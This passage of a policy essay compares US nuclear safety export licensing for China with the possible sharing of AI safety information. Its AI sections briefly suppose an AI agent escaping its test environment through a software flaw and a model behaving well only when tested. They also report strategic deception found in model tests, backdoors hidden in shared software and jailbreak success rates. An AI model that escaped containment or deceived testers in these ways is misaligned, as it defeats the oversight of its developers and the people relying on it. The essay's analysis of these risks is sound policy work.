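A fuel problem at CGN's Taishan plant in Guangdong province tested these rules in 2021. The plant has two French-designed EPR reactors. CGN controls the joint venture that owns them, and the French utility EDF has a 30 percent stake. After unit 1 was refuelled in October 2020, its operators noticed radioactive gases building up in the cooling water. The metal tubes around a handful of its more than 60,000 fuel rods had broken, according to Nuclear News' *Power & Operations* (2021).

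Framatome, the French company that developed the reactor, wanted American technical help with the problem. Part 810 applies to American know-how even when a French company is passing it on, so Framatome needed US permission. CNN's *US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility* reports that the company sent the Energy Department a request for operational safety assistance on 3 June 2021. Five days later it asked for a faster review, warning of "an imminent radiological threat to the site and to the public". It also wrote that the Chinese regulator had more than doubled the plant's limit for releasing gas, and that unit 1 had already reached 90 percent of the new limit.

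The National Security Council held several meetings about this in a week, two of them at deputy level. American officials contacted the French and Chinese governments and concluded that the plant was not in crisis. On 14 June Framatome said publicly, in *Information related to Taishan's reactor number 1* (2021), that Taishan was "operating within the safety parameters". The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International thought CNN had caused a fuss over a minor matter.

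The rules may help explain why Framatome sounded much more alarmed in private than in public. An applicant that can get a quick answer only in an emergency has a reason to describe its problem as one. CNN reported that the department could grant the waiver on only two grounds, one of which was an imminent radiological threat. Framatome used those exact words.

Still, EDF said in July that it would have shut the reactor down to investigate if the plant had been in France (Nuclear News, 2021). Taishan seems to have had the kind of fault that the operational safety route was meant for, serious enough to need expert attention but not yet a danger to the public. The department had 45 days, until 18 July, to answer the original request.

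The department's answer is not public, so it is unclear whether officials were prepared to put safety ahead of the CGN bar in at least some cases, or whether the largest reactor company in China could not get American help even with leaking fuel. The case does show that Framatome thought it worth asking, and that a request about a few fuel rods could reach the National Security Council.

### Ford's case for the policy

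Ford made the fullest public case for the restrictions in a 2018 speech at Los Alamos, three months before the policy came out. When a supplier sends technology to a civilian buyer abroad, export controls depend on promises from the buyer and its government to keep the technology from the military. Ford argued that such promises meant very little in China because of military-civil fusion, a national policy to remove the barriers between civilian and defence industries. Xi Jinping oversees military-civil fusion personally. Ford concluded that if China could get hold of a technology and its military wanted it, no commitment on an export licence would stop the military from getting it.

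A year later, *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* (Ford, 2019) gave more detail. CGN was developing floating reactors with a state shipbuilder that also supported China's programmes for nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. Ford said that this shipbuilder was illicitly using Western nuclear software for such work, and that Chinese naval engineers had published research showing that they used American and other Western technology. This is the best evidence in either speech because it concerns what the military did with civilian technology, and it helps explain the refusal to export source code.

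Ford also answered the companies' old objection that China already had nuclear weapons. He said the reactors in China's current submarines were decades behind NATO's. If he was right, Western reactor technology could still help China's navy a great deal.

Other parts of Ford's argument are weaker. He relied heavily on the Ho case and the hacking of Westinghouse, but CGN and the hackers had bypassed the licensing system, so stricter licensing would not have stopped them. Stricter rules may even make theft more attractive by closing the legal route. Ford could reply that the United States should at least not give China what it would otherwise have to steal.

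His argument about promises is also a problem for the policy he was defending. The presumption in favour of safety depends on an end-user check, but the check covers only the recipient. If Chinese organizations have to share whatever the military wants, a harmless power station is not much safer as a recipient than a naval laboratory. Officials would have to rely instead on the technical analysis, and ask what a submarine designer could do with the information. Some safety knowledge, such as a routine for checking that operators have closed the right valves, would pass that test easily, but the design of a better coolant pump would not.

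Ford also criticised Chinese nuclear safety. He said the industry had grown faster than its regulators could manage and that its three big state companies had cut corners to save time and money. In one case, a subsidiary of China National Nuclear Corporation rejected a recommended training programme that would have helped it qualify the Hualong One. Ford used these examples to warn other countries against buying Chinese reactors. They are also a good reason to offer Chinese operators more safety help, although a company that turns down training may not make much use of advice.

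### The industry's objections

American companies' objections were fairly mild. In the Nuclear Energy Institute's *DOE Announces Restrictions on Commercial Nuclear Trade with China*, the institute's vice president Dan Lipman accepted that the government had legitimate concerns. But he said the policy would clearly have a significant effect because it would shut several kinds of American technology out of the world's largest nuclear market. He asked the government to apply the rules carefully to limit the commercial harm.

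The institute expected the policy to have little effect on the AP1000 technology that the government had already approved. The companies stood to lose future business, particularly in small and advanced reactors. Some may also have been relieved to have any policy at all, after applications had stalled for more than a year. The Energy Department and the NRC promised to meet with applicants immediately to clear the backlog.

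Ford himself had acknowledged that leaving the market had a drawback. He said in 2018 that the United States got much of its influence over safety standards through nuclear trade, and that its share of the international nuclear market had fallen from 90 percent to 20 percent in 30 years. China probably learned more about safety from the AP1000 sale, for example, than from the official projects. The 2018 policy nevertheless favours safety advice, the smaller channel, over reactor sales. An American company that wants to advise an existing Chinese plant on safety still has a presumption of approval, but it can hardly sell China the technology for a new and safer kind of reactor.

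It is less clear that the restrictions hurt Chinese nuclear power. The American Nuclear Society's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025) quotes an analyst with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said that American controls on chips had "real teeth" but those on nuclear technology did not, because China had replaced so many imported parts. A Chinese analyst has a reason to play down the controls. But if the claim is true, the controls may reduce American companies' sales, and any influence that comes with them, without slowing China much.

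### Tighter limits on CGN

The government kept adding restrictions on CGN. By June 2021 the company was on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need special permission to receive American goods and technology. On 27 September 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspended the general licences that had let exporters send CGN radioactive material and deuterium without applying first. The suspension took effect immediately and has no end date, according to the NRC's *Order Suspending General License Authority to Export Radioactive Material and Deuterium* (2021).

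Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, is used in reactors and in some nuclear weapons. *U.S. Suspends Nuclear Trade With Chinese Group* (Hurtado, 2021) connected the order to worries about China's growing arsenal. That April, the head of US Strategic Command had warned that new Chinese reactors could greatly increase the production of plutonium for weapons. The NRC's order cited the executive branch's judgement about national security and gave no example of CGN diverting anything.

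The order may have affected some ordinary safety work. Power stations use small radioactive sources to calibrate their radiation monitors, for example. An exporter now needs a specific licence to supply CGN with one, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* applies the bar to the Lufeng power station by name because CGN owns the site. For an American supplier, a Chinese reactor's owner can therefore matter more than its design. The agency was still posting the document in October 2025. The 2018 policy appears to have remained in force through December 2026, while the Energy Department was making it easier to export to other countries, such as Thailand.

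### The 2025 suspension of equipment licences

The next interruption came from the Commerce Department, which controls much of the equipment outside the reactor. On 6 June 2025 Reuters reported that the department had suspended licences to sell parts and equipment to Chinese nuclear power plants. Four people familiar with the matter confirmed the suspensions, and two of them said they affected business worth hundreds of millions of dollars. American suppliers of this equipment include Westinghouse and Emerson, which makes measuring instruments.

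The suspension came during a trade dispute. China was restricting exports of rare earths and other critical metals, and within two weeks the United States had also limited sales of jet engines, ethane and chip-design software. The Commerce Department said only that it was reviewing exports of strategic significance. Reuters could not establish whether the nuclear restrictions were part of the dispute, but the timing suggests they were.

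The two governments then reached a deal under which China would approve rare earth exports and the United States would lift its limits on chip software, ethane and jet engines, KVIA reported. That list did not include nuclear equipment. The software companies regained access in early July, but Reuters could not confirm in *US lifts chip design software curbs on China* that the nuclear suppliers had. *GE Allowed to Resume Jet Engine Shipments to China* mentions the nuclear suspension without reporting an end to it. It remains unclear whether the Commerce Department later restored the nuclear suppliers' licences.

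The episode matters for safety because the US government divides its controls between departments. The Energy Department's presumption in favour of operational safety under Part 810 doesn't apply to backup generators or instruments that need a Commerce Department licence, so a plant could get advice on maintaining a piece of equipment and then be unable to buy the spare part. The Energy Department's policy at least bases decisions on the recipient and the technology. The 2025 suspension stopped sales under licences that the government had already granted, apparently for reasons that had little to do with either.

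### The missing count of safety approvals

There appears to be no public count of the safety transfers that the Energy Department has approved for China since the 2018 policy, though such a count would be the obvious way to judge it. Strangis listed 28 activities connected with specific authorizations in fiscal year 2020, but that figure covers all countries and all kinds of technology. The department's published approval figures for 2019 and 2020 don't separate out safety either, and companies' reports on generally authorized work are confidential.

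Congress knows more because the 2015 law requires the Secretary to describe new authorizations for China to eight committees at least every 90 days. The notice sent before each authorization must state whether any of the agencies consulted objected or asked for conditions. The Secretary must also report every year on whether China is following the terms of its authorizations and what the United States has done about any violations. These reports could show how often officials have helped Chinese reactors run more safely, and whether China kept its promises afterwards.

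Without them, it is unclear whether the safety presumption led to dozens of approvals or to none. Even a low number would be hard to interpret, because companies may have decided that a small safety contract in China was not worth the paperwork or the political risk. A full account would need to include the requests that the department refused, those that companies withdrew, and how long each request took.

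### Unofficial talks at the Beijing centre

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026) reports that official engagement between the two countries on nuclear security has also broken down because of strategic competition. The training centre near Beijing that they opened together in 2016 is still running, under China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center, but Thorpe (2026) thinks it would now be exceedingly difficult for the two governments to build anything similar.

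Since 2018, experts from the two countries have met several times in a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks whose participants don't negotiate for their governments. The latest meeting took place at the Beijing centre on 28 and 29 July 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative organized it with the centre's operator and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association.

The participants discussed how to protect nuclear facilities from military attack, how to strengthen the international convention on guarding nuclear material before its 2027 review, and how artificial intelligence (AI) might help guards and inspectors. According to Thorpe, they thought AI could test more realistic attack scenarios and improve the tracking of material, especially in transit. They also worried about AI-driven cyberattacks, machine errors and people relying too much on the software. They agreed that humans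 must stay involved at every stage when nuclear facilities use AI, and that the IAEA should have the money and authority to oversee its use in nuclear security.

Meetings like this keep specialists in touch and carry little political risk. They are a poor substitute for the earlier projects, in which American and Chinese teams installed sensors and removed abandoned radioactive sources. An unofficial delegation can recommend such work but cannot authorize it.

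One subject in July was the security of small modular reactors. Both delegations recognized that these reactors would need extra protection, which could cancel out much of the savings from modular construction. Experts can discuss this freely as long as they stick to public information. If an American company then applied to give a Chinese builder controlled technology for a small light-water reactor, its application would face a presumption of denial.

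## How AI safety exchange came to be compared with nuclear safety assistance

Since 2018, written US policy has favoured helping Chinese reactors run safely. No comparable policy exists for AI safety information, meaning information intended to make AI systems less dangerous, such as incident reports, test methods, safeguards and risk procedures. People who want Americans to share some of this information with China have mostly used permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks for nuclear weapons, as their nuclear precedent, rather than the licensing of reactor assistance. Washington described PALs to Moscow but refused to do the same for Beijing.

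### From weapon locks to AI

Jason Matheny, a former head of research for the US intelligence agencies, called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". The idea is appealing because a Permissive Action Link prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon without increasing its explosive power. If engineers could build something similar for AI, the United States could give it to a rival without making the rival's AI more capable.

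Matheny was also a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. The commission's early work on cooperation focused on allies. Matheny told the podcast Eye on AI (2020) that its recommendations included a working group with allies and partners, and war games involving AI. The commission's final report, in 2021, dealt more with rivals, mainly in the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commission opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons because it expected Russian and Chinese commitments to be "empty ones", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. But it also worried about the use of AI in battlefield decisions, and favoured talks with both countries about how AI could make a crisis worse.

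Christopher Ford also doubted China's promises on nuclear technology. Permissive action links (PALs), which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, partly avoid this problem because a government that receives a good lock has its own reasons to use it. This may be why PALs appeal to people who don't expect much from arms control.

Jeffrey Ding's comparison of four nuclear cases then gave the idea some historical evidence, and others applied it to AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the research institute that Matheny by then led, uses PALs as its main example. It recommends that American experts start meeting Chinese experts now, so that the two sides can cooperate later if they need to. In RAND's account, earlier contact helped the United States share PALs with the Soviet Union, and a lack of contact made it harder to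 share them with China.

The history doesn't fit this account neatly, since Moscow learned about PALs with hardly any such contact and Beijing did not get them despite years of it. Early meetings about AI may still be worthwhile, but the Chinese case suggests that they won't lead to technical help unless governments allow it.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) discusses permissive action links (PALs) in only one paragraph and takes the history from Ding. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, *Foreign Affairs*, 2026) mentions the Cold War sharing of technology to prevent unauthorized nuclear use but doesn't name PALs.

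None of these three works mentions Part 810 or proposes a licence for AI safety information. Bucknall and colleagues come closest, noting that researchers may have to check the Commerce Department's list of controlled items before working with foreign partners.

Reactor safety assistance is probably a better comparison for AI safety exchange than help with weapon locks. A lock adds little to a weapon's power, whereas much AI safety work, like many reactor safety features, also improves performance.

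### Better brakes and faster driving

RAND argues that safety help could strengthen China in two ways. Some safety techniques also make AI systems more capable. Others could lead Chinese organizations to use AI in more dangerous settings, much as a driver with good brakes may go faster. For example, an army might deploy a somewhat safer but still unreliable system, which could then start a crisis. RAND compares this to the American decision to withhold PALs from Pakistan, made partly because officials feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons readier to fire.

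The usual reply is that China's researchers are very good and will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true, but thinks that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That concern is fair for techniques that China lacks, but it doesn't justify withholding what Chinese companies already know.

The argument that better safety would let China deploy AI faster is weaker for commercial AI, because Chinese companies have not waited for better safeguards before releasing models. Knight and Singer cite US government research on R1-0528, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released even though it accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard jailbreaks, which get around a model's safety controls, produced harmful answers 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable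 American models. Armies and power companies presumably care more about reliability, so RAND's worry makes more sense for them.

Bucknall and colleagues separate the risks of joint safety research more finely. Such research could advance the most capable AI everywhere, or it could help a rival catch up, which a leading country would mind more. It could also expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid, or let one side sabotage the other, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

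They applied these tests to four areas of work. Methods for verifying claims about AI systems and shared procedures looked less risky than shared infrastructure and joint work on testing. They did not try to measure the benefits, so their ranking doesn't show where exchange would prevent the most harm. Nuclear licensing is similarly biased towards ordinary advice.

### Incident reports and risk procedures

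Sharing incident reports usually transfers the least capability. In these reports, a company describes what its AI system did, what harm followed and, if possible, why. RAND considers incident reporting a nontechnical and fairly safe subject. It also thinks the United States can learn something from China, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting.

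Bucknall and colleagues want countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should learn about each kind. Public incident databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies don't disclose.

But an incident report can be more sensitive than this suggests. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escapes its developer's test environment. The developer could help others by explaining which software flaw the agent used, but until someone fixes the flaw, the explanation would also help attackers. A report that leaves out the flaw is safer to send, but the recipient then can't check for it.

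Sharing risk procedures also transfers little AI capability and reveals few technical secrets. These procedures set out how a developer decides whether a system is safe enough to release, and who can stop the release. RAND's examples include the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a similar one from a Chinese industry alliance, and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises specific safeguards if its AI reaches a certain level of ability. RAND concedes that sharing some of this could encourage wider use of AI, as better brakes could encourage more driving.

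Bucknall and colleagues find shared procedures attractive because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. The main danger is political, because governments and companies try to shape international standards in their own favour. Procedures for protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, need more care because anyone who has the weights can run the model. Two countries could agree on general standards for this protection, but a company that described its own defences in detail would be helping thieves.

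### Dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI system could help someone do serious harm, such as by attacking a computer network or making a pathogen. RAND points out that a test of hacking ability could also help a developer train that ability. If the test comes with tasks and automatic scoring, for instance, the developer can have a model practise the tasks and reward it each time it succeeds.

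Bucknall and colleagues add that a good test lets anyone building a dangerous system measure their progress. They are also wary of sharing elicitation techniques, which testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. An American tester who shared a new technique like this could help the recipient improve its own models.

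Knight and Singer sensibly suggest sharing how to run a test but not the tactics or the findings. In one of their examples, people with different levels of expertise work in a secure laboratory, some with help from AI. Researchers measure whether that help lets people make dangerous compounds faster or more accurately than they could from published papers. Americans and Chinese could discuss how to secure the laboratory and which harmless experiments can stand in for dangerous ones, without revealing how their experts get an AI system to help.

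A test's reliability depends on how well testers elicit the model's capabilities. If Chinese testers learn how to organize a study but use weak elicitation tactics, they may conclude that a dangerous model is safe. The United States creates a similar problem by refusing to export source code for reactor software.

Chinese testers already have experience, however. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in seven areas of serious risk, Knight and Singer report. It found biological and chemical risks in most of the models and signs of strategic deception in several. General advice from Americans would therefore add fairly little to China's abilities, which makes the advice safer to share but also less useful.

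The UK AI Security Institute has published Inspect, software for running tests. Bucknall and colleagues think general software of this kind probably doesn't expose sensitive information. A developer can use it without receiving anyone else's dangerous tasks.

Knight and Singer also favor sharing safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and limits on what an AI agent may do. Companies can discuss these without explaining how they built the model. But Knight and Singer also note that open-source models dominate China's AI industry. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the filters, so these safeguards would be most useful for services that Chinese companies run themselves.

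### Training methods and interpretability

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly. RAND calls RLHF directly dual use because it works whatever values the raters have. An American company can use it to encourage respect for freedom, and a Chinese company to encourage loyalty to the Communist Party. RLHF also makes AI systems more useful in general, so Bucknall and colleagues cite it as an example of a safety technique that improves performance.

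It is too late to keep the basic method from China, because researchers have been publishing on it for years. *Safe RLHF*, the paper that Bucknall and colleagues cite on this point, came from Peking University. American companies can still withhold unpublished details, such as how they choose raters and how they catch models that learn to please raters dishonestly. RAND's argument about a lead of a few months is strongest for these details, since the ones that make a system more trustworthy may also make it a better product.

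Interpretability research is harder to classify. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal parts of an AI system do, partly to get better evidence that it is safe. According to RAND, their discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These designs were no safer, but they let developers do more with fewer chips, which is what Chinese companies under American chip controls need.

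A few cases are weak grounds for restricting a whole field, especially one that publishes so much, but nobody can tell in advance which discovery will lead to a better design. Knight and Singer would rule out any exchange that requires access to a model's inner workings. This protects trade secrets, but if a model can behave well whenever it is being tested, outside testing may miss the problem, and researchers may need to look inside. The information that would do most to advance capabilities could then also be the most useful for preventing a disaster.

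### What US export law covers

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most exports of dual-use goods, software and technology, including AI. They do not cover published information, which the public can get and pass on freely, or fundamental research that researchers intend and are free to publish. An American company can therefore put a test method on its website for Chinese laboratories to read.

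Unpublished technology is usually subject to the EAR, but whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the technology is, who will receive it and what they will use it for. If the control list has no specific entry for a technology, a company can generally send it to China without a licence, unless the recipient is on the Entity List or the rules on military uses apply. In 2025 the Commerce Department added the Chinese AI developer Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the Entity List. Separate provisions restrict Americans from supporting foreign military intelligence, even when they transfer nothing the EAR would otherwise control.

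As under Part 810, telling a foreign employee about controlled technology can count as an export. Both systems also have the odd result that an American company may publish a safety technique for everyone, including the Chinese military, but might need a licence to explain it privately to a researcher at a listed Chinese institute. Publishing is a good way to share risk procedures without this problem, but a very bad way to share details of an unfixed security flaw.

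For a few months in 2025, the law seemed about to become stricter. In January the department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that created a control on the weights of the most powerful AI models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, except those whose weights were already public. In May, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The announcement did not itself repeal the rule, and it is unclear whether the department has since formally repealed it.

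### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic

The department soon showed that it could control AI models without such a rule. It can use an "is informed" letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent such a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence for any export of its Mythos and Fable models, including giving access to any foreign person anywhere, even its own foreign employees.

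Anthropic responded by disabling access to both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters saw a copy. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Reuters report that Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In a *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), posted by Representative Liccardo's office, members of Congress wrote that they understood the legal basis to be section 744.22(b) of the EAR. That section deals with exports that could serve foreign military intelligence.

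The department relaxed the controls two weeks later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick withdrew the controls completely within three weeks of the first letter. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he cited the department's evaluation of the risk that someone would divert the models.

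Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June controls and were not required to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Review by several agencies under Part 810 is slow but makes sudden reversals less likely, whereas a Commerce Department letter can take effect the same day.

The June letter was about access to models, not safety information. It could still have interfered with safety work, because foreign employees lost access to the models along with everyone else. It also makes the rules harder to predict. A company that can send a test method to Shanghai under the EAR today can't be sure that it still can next month. Nuclear suppliers faced the same uncertainty in June 2025, when the Commerce Department suspended licences it had already granted.

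### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

While the law remained unsettled, the two governments began to set up an official channel. Their first dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, had gone badly. Knight and Singer say this was because the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who were more interested in chip controls. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

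That September, before another summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

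The US and Chinese public statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are very short and differ slightly. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese version uses "AI" and places the exchange "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points to a bigger gap. It is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel and what information each side would give.

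Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). There appears to be no public record of whether the November dialogue took place.

Incidents were a reasonable place to start. Participants at an unofficial meeting of American and Chinese experts on AI and nuclear energy thought the two countries were most likely to cooperate on technical subjects and incident prevention, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's summary, *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026). But safety assistance goes much further than a warning after something has gone wrong. In the nuclear industry, a 1986 convention, which governments adopted within months of the Chernobyl accident, requires countries to report accidents whose radioactive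 releases could significantly affect their neighbours. Engineers also exchange advice on preventing such accidents.

The channel connects governments, but most serious AI incidents would probably begin inside companies. The announcements do not explain how a company's information would reach the other side, or whether the company could speak directly to its Chinese counterpart.

### How far reactors resemble AI systems

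Officials who license nuclear safety help have several advantages, one of which is that reactors are huge, fixed buildings that they can count. An AI model is a file that a company can copy in minutes, and once the weights are public, nobody knows how many copies are running. Large data centres and the companies able to train the most advanced models are much easier to count, so an American official could have a good idea of which laboratory was getting help, but not of everywhere its models would end up.

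Inspection is also weaker for AI, because the IAEA can inspect some Chinese reactors but no international body has a similar right to visit AI developers. Bucknall and colleagues describe early research on checking how much computing power a developer has used, or whether it trained a model on a particular set of data. They warn that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security, and that a country could hide a backdoor in the checking system to fake compliance.

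Nuclear safety assistance and AI safety exchange differ less than they seem to, because knowledge has always been the hard thing to control in both. Nuclear inspectors can track material but not what engineers learn.

Shared standards exist for AI, but they are much less detailed than those for reactors. An exporter of reactor advice has to name a safety standard, and an exporter of AI safety information could similarly cite the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul or the safety framework China updated in September 2025. The Chinese framework covers several dangers that also worry American developers, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and AI that copies itself beyond human control. But these documents mostly identify risks and call for procedures, and they don't set technical limits comparable to the maximum temperature allowed for reactor fuel.

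Knight and Singer are hopeful that this can change. Boeing and Airbus compete fiercely under common safety standards, and China tightened its rules on gene editing after a Chinese scientist secretly edited the genes of newborn twins in 2018. But they also say AI is harder because the systems keep changing after release and people use them in ways that their developers never expected. A standard for a particular model may be out of date before two governments agree on it.

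The comparison is weakest on military use. Advice on running a power station more safely does not readily help anyone build a better warhead, and officials can usually identify the exceptions, such as a pump that would suit a submarine. But the same AI model might answer customers' questions and help plan an attack, and a training method that makes it follow instructions more reliably is useful for both. Incident reports and release procedures are much closer to ordinary reactor advice, since they add little to what a military system can do.

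The United States has a more direct interest in the safety of Chinese AI than it had in the safety of Chinese reactors, which strengthens the case for sharing. A reactor accident does most of its damage nearby, but someone in Dallas can download a Chinese model with weak safeguards and use it to attack an American hospital.

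## What a similar licence for AI safety information would require

No US agency has proposed a licence for sharing AI safety information with China, and there appears to be no published design for one. The requirements described here are inferred from Part 810 and the 2018 China policy.

Part 810's safety clauses permit activities that would otherwise be illegal. Most AI safety information can already be shared without a licence, so requiring one for all of it would make exchange harder.

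A sensible licence would apply only where the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) already require permission, for example because the recipient is on the Entity List. It would make that permission quicker and more predictable. A company unsure whether it needs permission could also ask for a written answer and rely on it for anything it sent before the rules changed. After the sudden controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, some companies would probably value a written answer more than the licence itself.

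### Legal authority and a deciding agency

The Commerce Department could create the licence under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its main authority over dual-use exports. The Act lets the department control items, license them and write exceptions. The department can issue these rules without first asking for public comment, so it could create a safety licence quickly, though a later administration could remove it just as quickly. A statute would last longer and could require the State Department's agreement, as section 57b does for nuclear work.

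The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the obvious agency to run the licence. The State, Defense and Energy Departments already review ordinary BIS licence applications. Commerce also has technical staff at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

The main thing missing is a published policy. Just Security says the department has regularly used private letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, often before issuing public rules, but it calls the breadth of the June order on Anthropic unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown, the department's claim that giving someone access to a model is an export was also new. A Harvard Law Review blog essay doubts that letting a foreign national use a model counts as "releasing" technology. These doubts matter less for a safety licence, because a company that emails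 a document or source code has plainly handed something over.

### Speech that is now free

A licence for explanations is harder to defend in court than a licence for machines. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that the constitutional problem is smaller, because courts have repeatedly upheld limits on source code based on what the code does, and source code expresses much more than weights do.

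Neither argument settles the matter for safety advice. When an engineer tells a Chinese colleague why a test missed a dangerous behaviour, that is much closer to ordinary speech than a file of model weights is. The safest course is to require no licence for such conversations unless the EAR already restrict them. Where they do, the licensing process would need clear standards and quick decisions. The government would have to justify any refusal, and companies would need a way to challenge it in court. Congress might have to provide one, because the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review.

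### The January 2026 chip rule

A Commerce Department rule on computer chips already combines several parts of such a licence. It took effect on 15 January, the day the Federal Register (2026) published it, and covers exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Applications to export these chips had faced a presumption of denial, but officials now review them case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The presumption still applies if the exporter does not certify that it meets the conditions or promise to meet them before shipping.

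Some of the conditions protect American buyers. For example, the total computing power of a chip model sent to China and Macau can be no more than half of what American customers have received. The others are closer to what a safety licence would need:

- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application says. It can have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee.
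- The exporter describes the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers.
- The exporter names any customers in China and seven other places, or with parent companies there, who will rent the chips remotely.
- A buyer who rents out computing power must not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

The rule also avoids a flaw in the 2018 nuclear policy, which set conflicting presumptions for new safety technology. If a chip application fits more than one review policy, the rule specifies which one applies.

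The chip export rule is only a partial model, because a laboratory can measure a chip's speed but has no standard way to measure how much an explanation would help a rival. The rule also does not require any safety benefit. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) argues that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power and train frontier models in the short term. Most safety information would add far less capability than these chips. A government willing to consider H200 sales to China would have trouble explaining why it refused to share a procedure for shutting down a faulty AI agent.

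### What counts as safety

The nuclear fast track requires naming a safety standard. An AI licence would also need a list of harms, because AI safety standards are so general that a company could probably find a line in one of them to support almost any improvement. The list might include AI systems acting outside their developer's control, help with biological weapons, and attacks on computer networks. Information would qualify if its main use was to prevent, detect or contain a listed harm and a recognized standard called for that kind of work.

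The US National Institute of Standards and Technology could publish the list and specify which standards count, including Chinese ones. RAND suggests the two countries could also discuss "red lines", the points at which a system's abilities or behaviour should cause more concern. Agreed red lines would give reviewers something closer to the technical limits that reactor engineers use.

The licence should cover testing and containing any existing model, released or not, but not advice on training the next one. The fast track is limited to existing reactors. Limiting an AI licence to released models would exclude much of the most important safety testing, which developers do before release.

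### Weighing safety against capability

AI has no official equivalent of the nuclear reviews, which consider both a transfer's safety benefit and what it adds to the recipient's abilities.

Reviewers could first ask the applicant to name, in writing, the accident the information would prevent and explain why published work is not enough. For difficult cases, an outside laboratory could run a trial in which two equally skilled teams get the same model, time and computing budget, but only one gets the material. If that team improved the model's general performance much more than the other did, the material would provide a large capability gain. A similar trial could show whether the material helped testers find more faults.

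Such trials would miss some risks. For example, a discovery about how models work might lead to a more efficient design a year later, after the trial had ended. The trials would also cost too much to be worth running for a ten-page procedure. But they would replace guesses with some evidence in the cases where officials are most likely to disagree.

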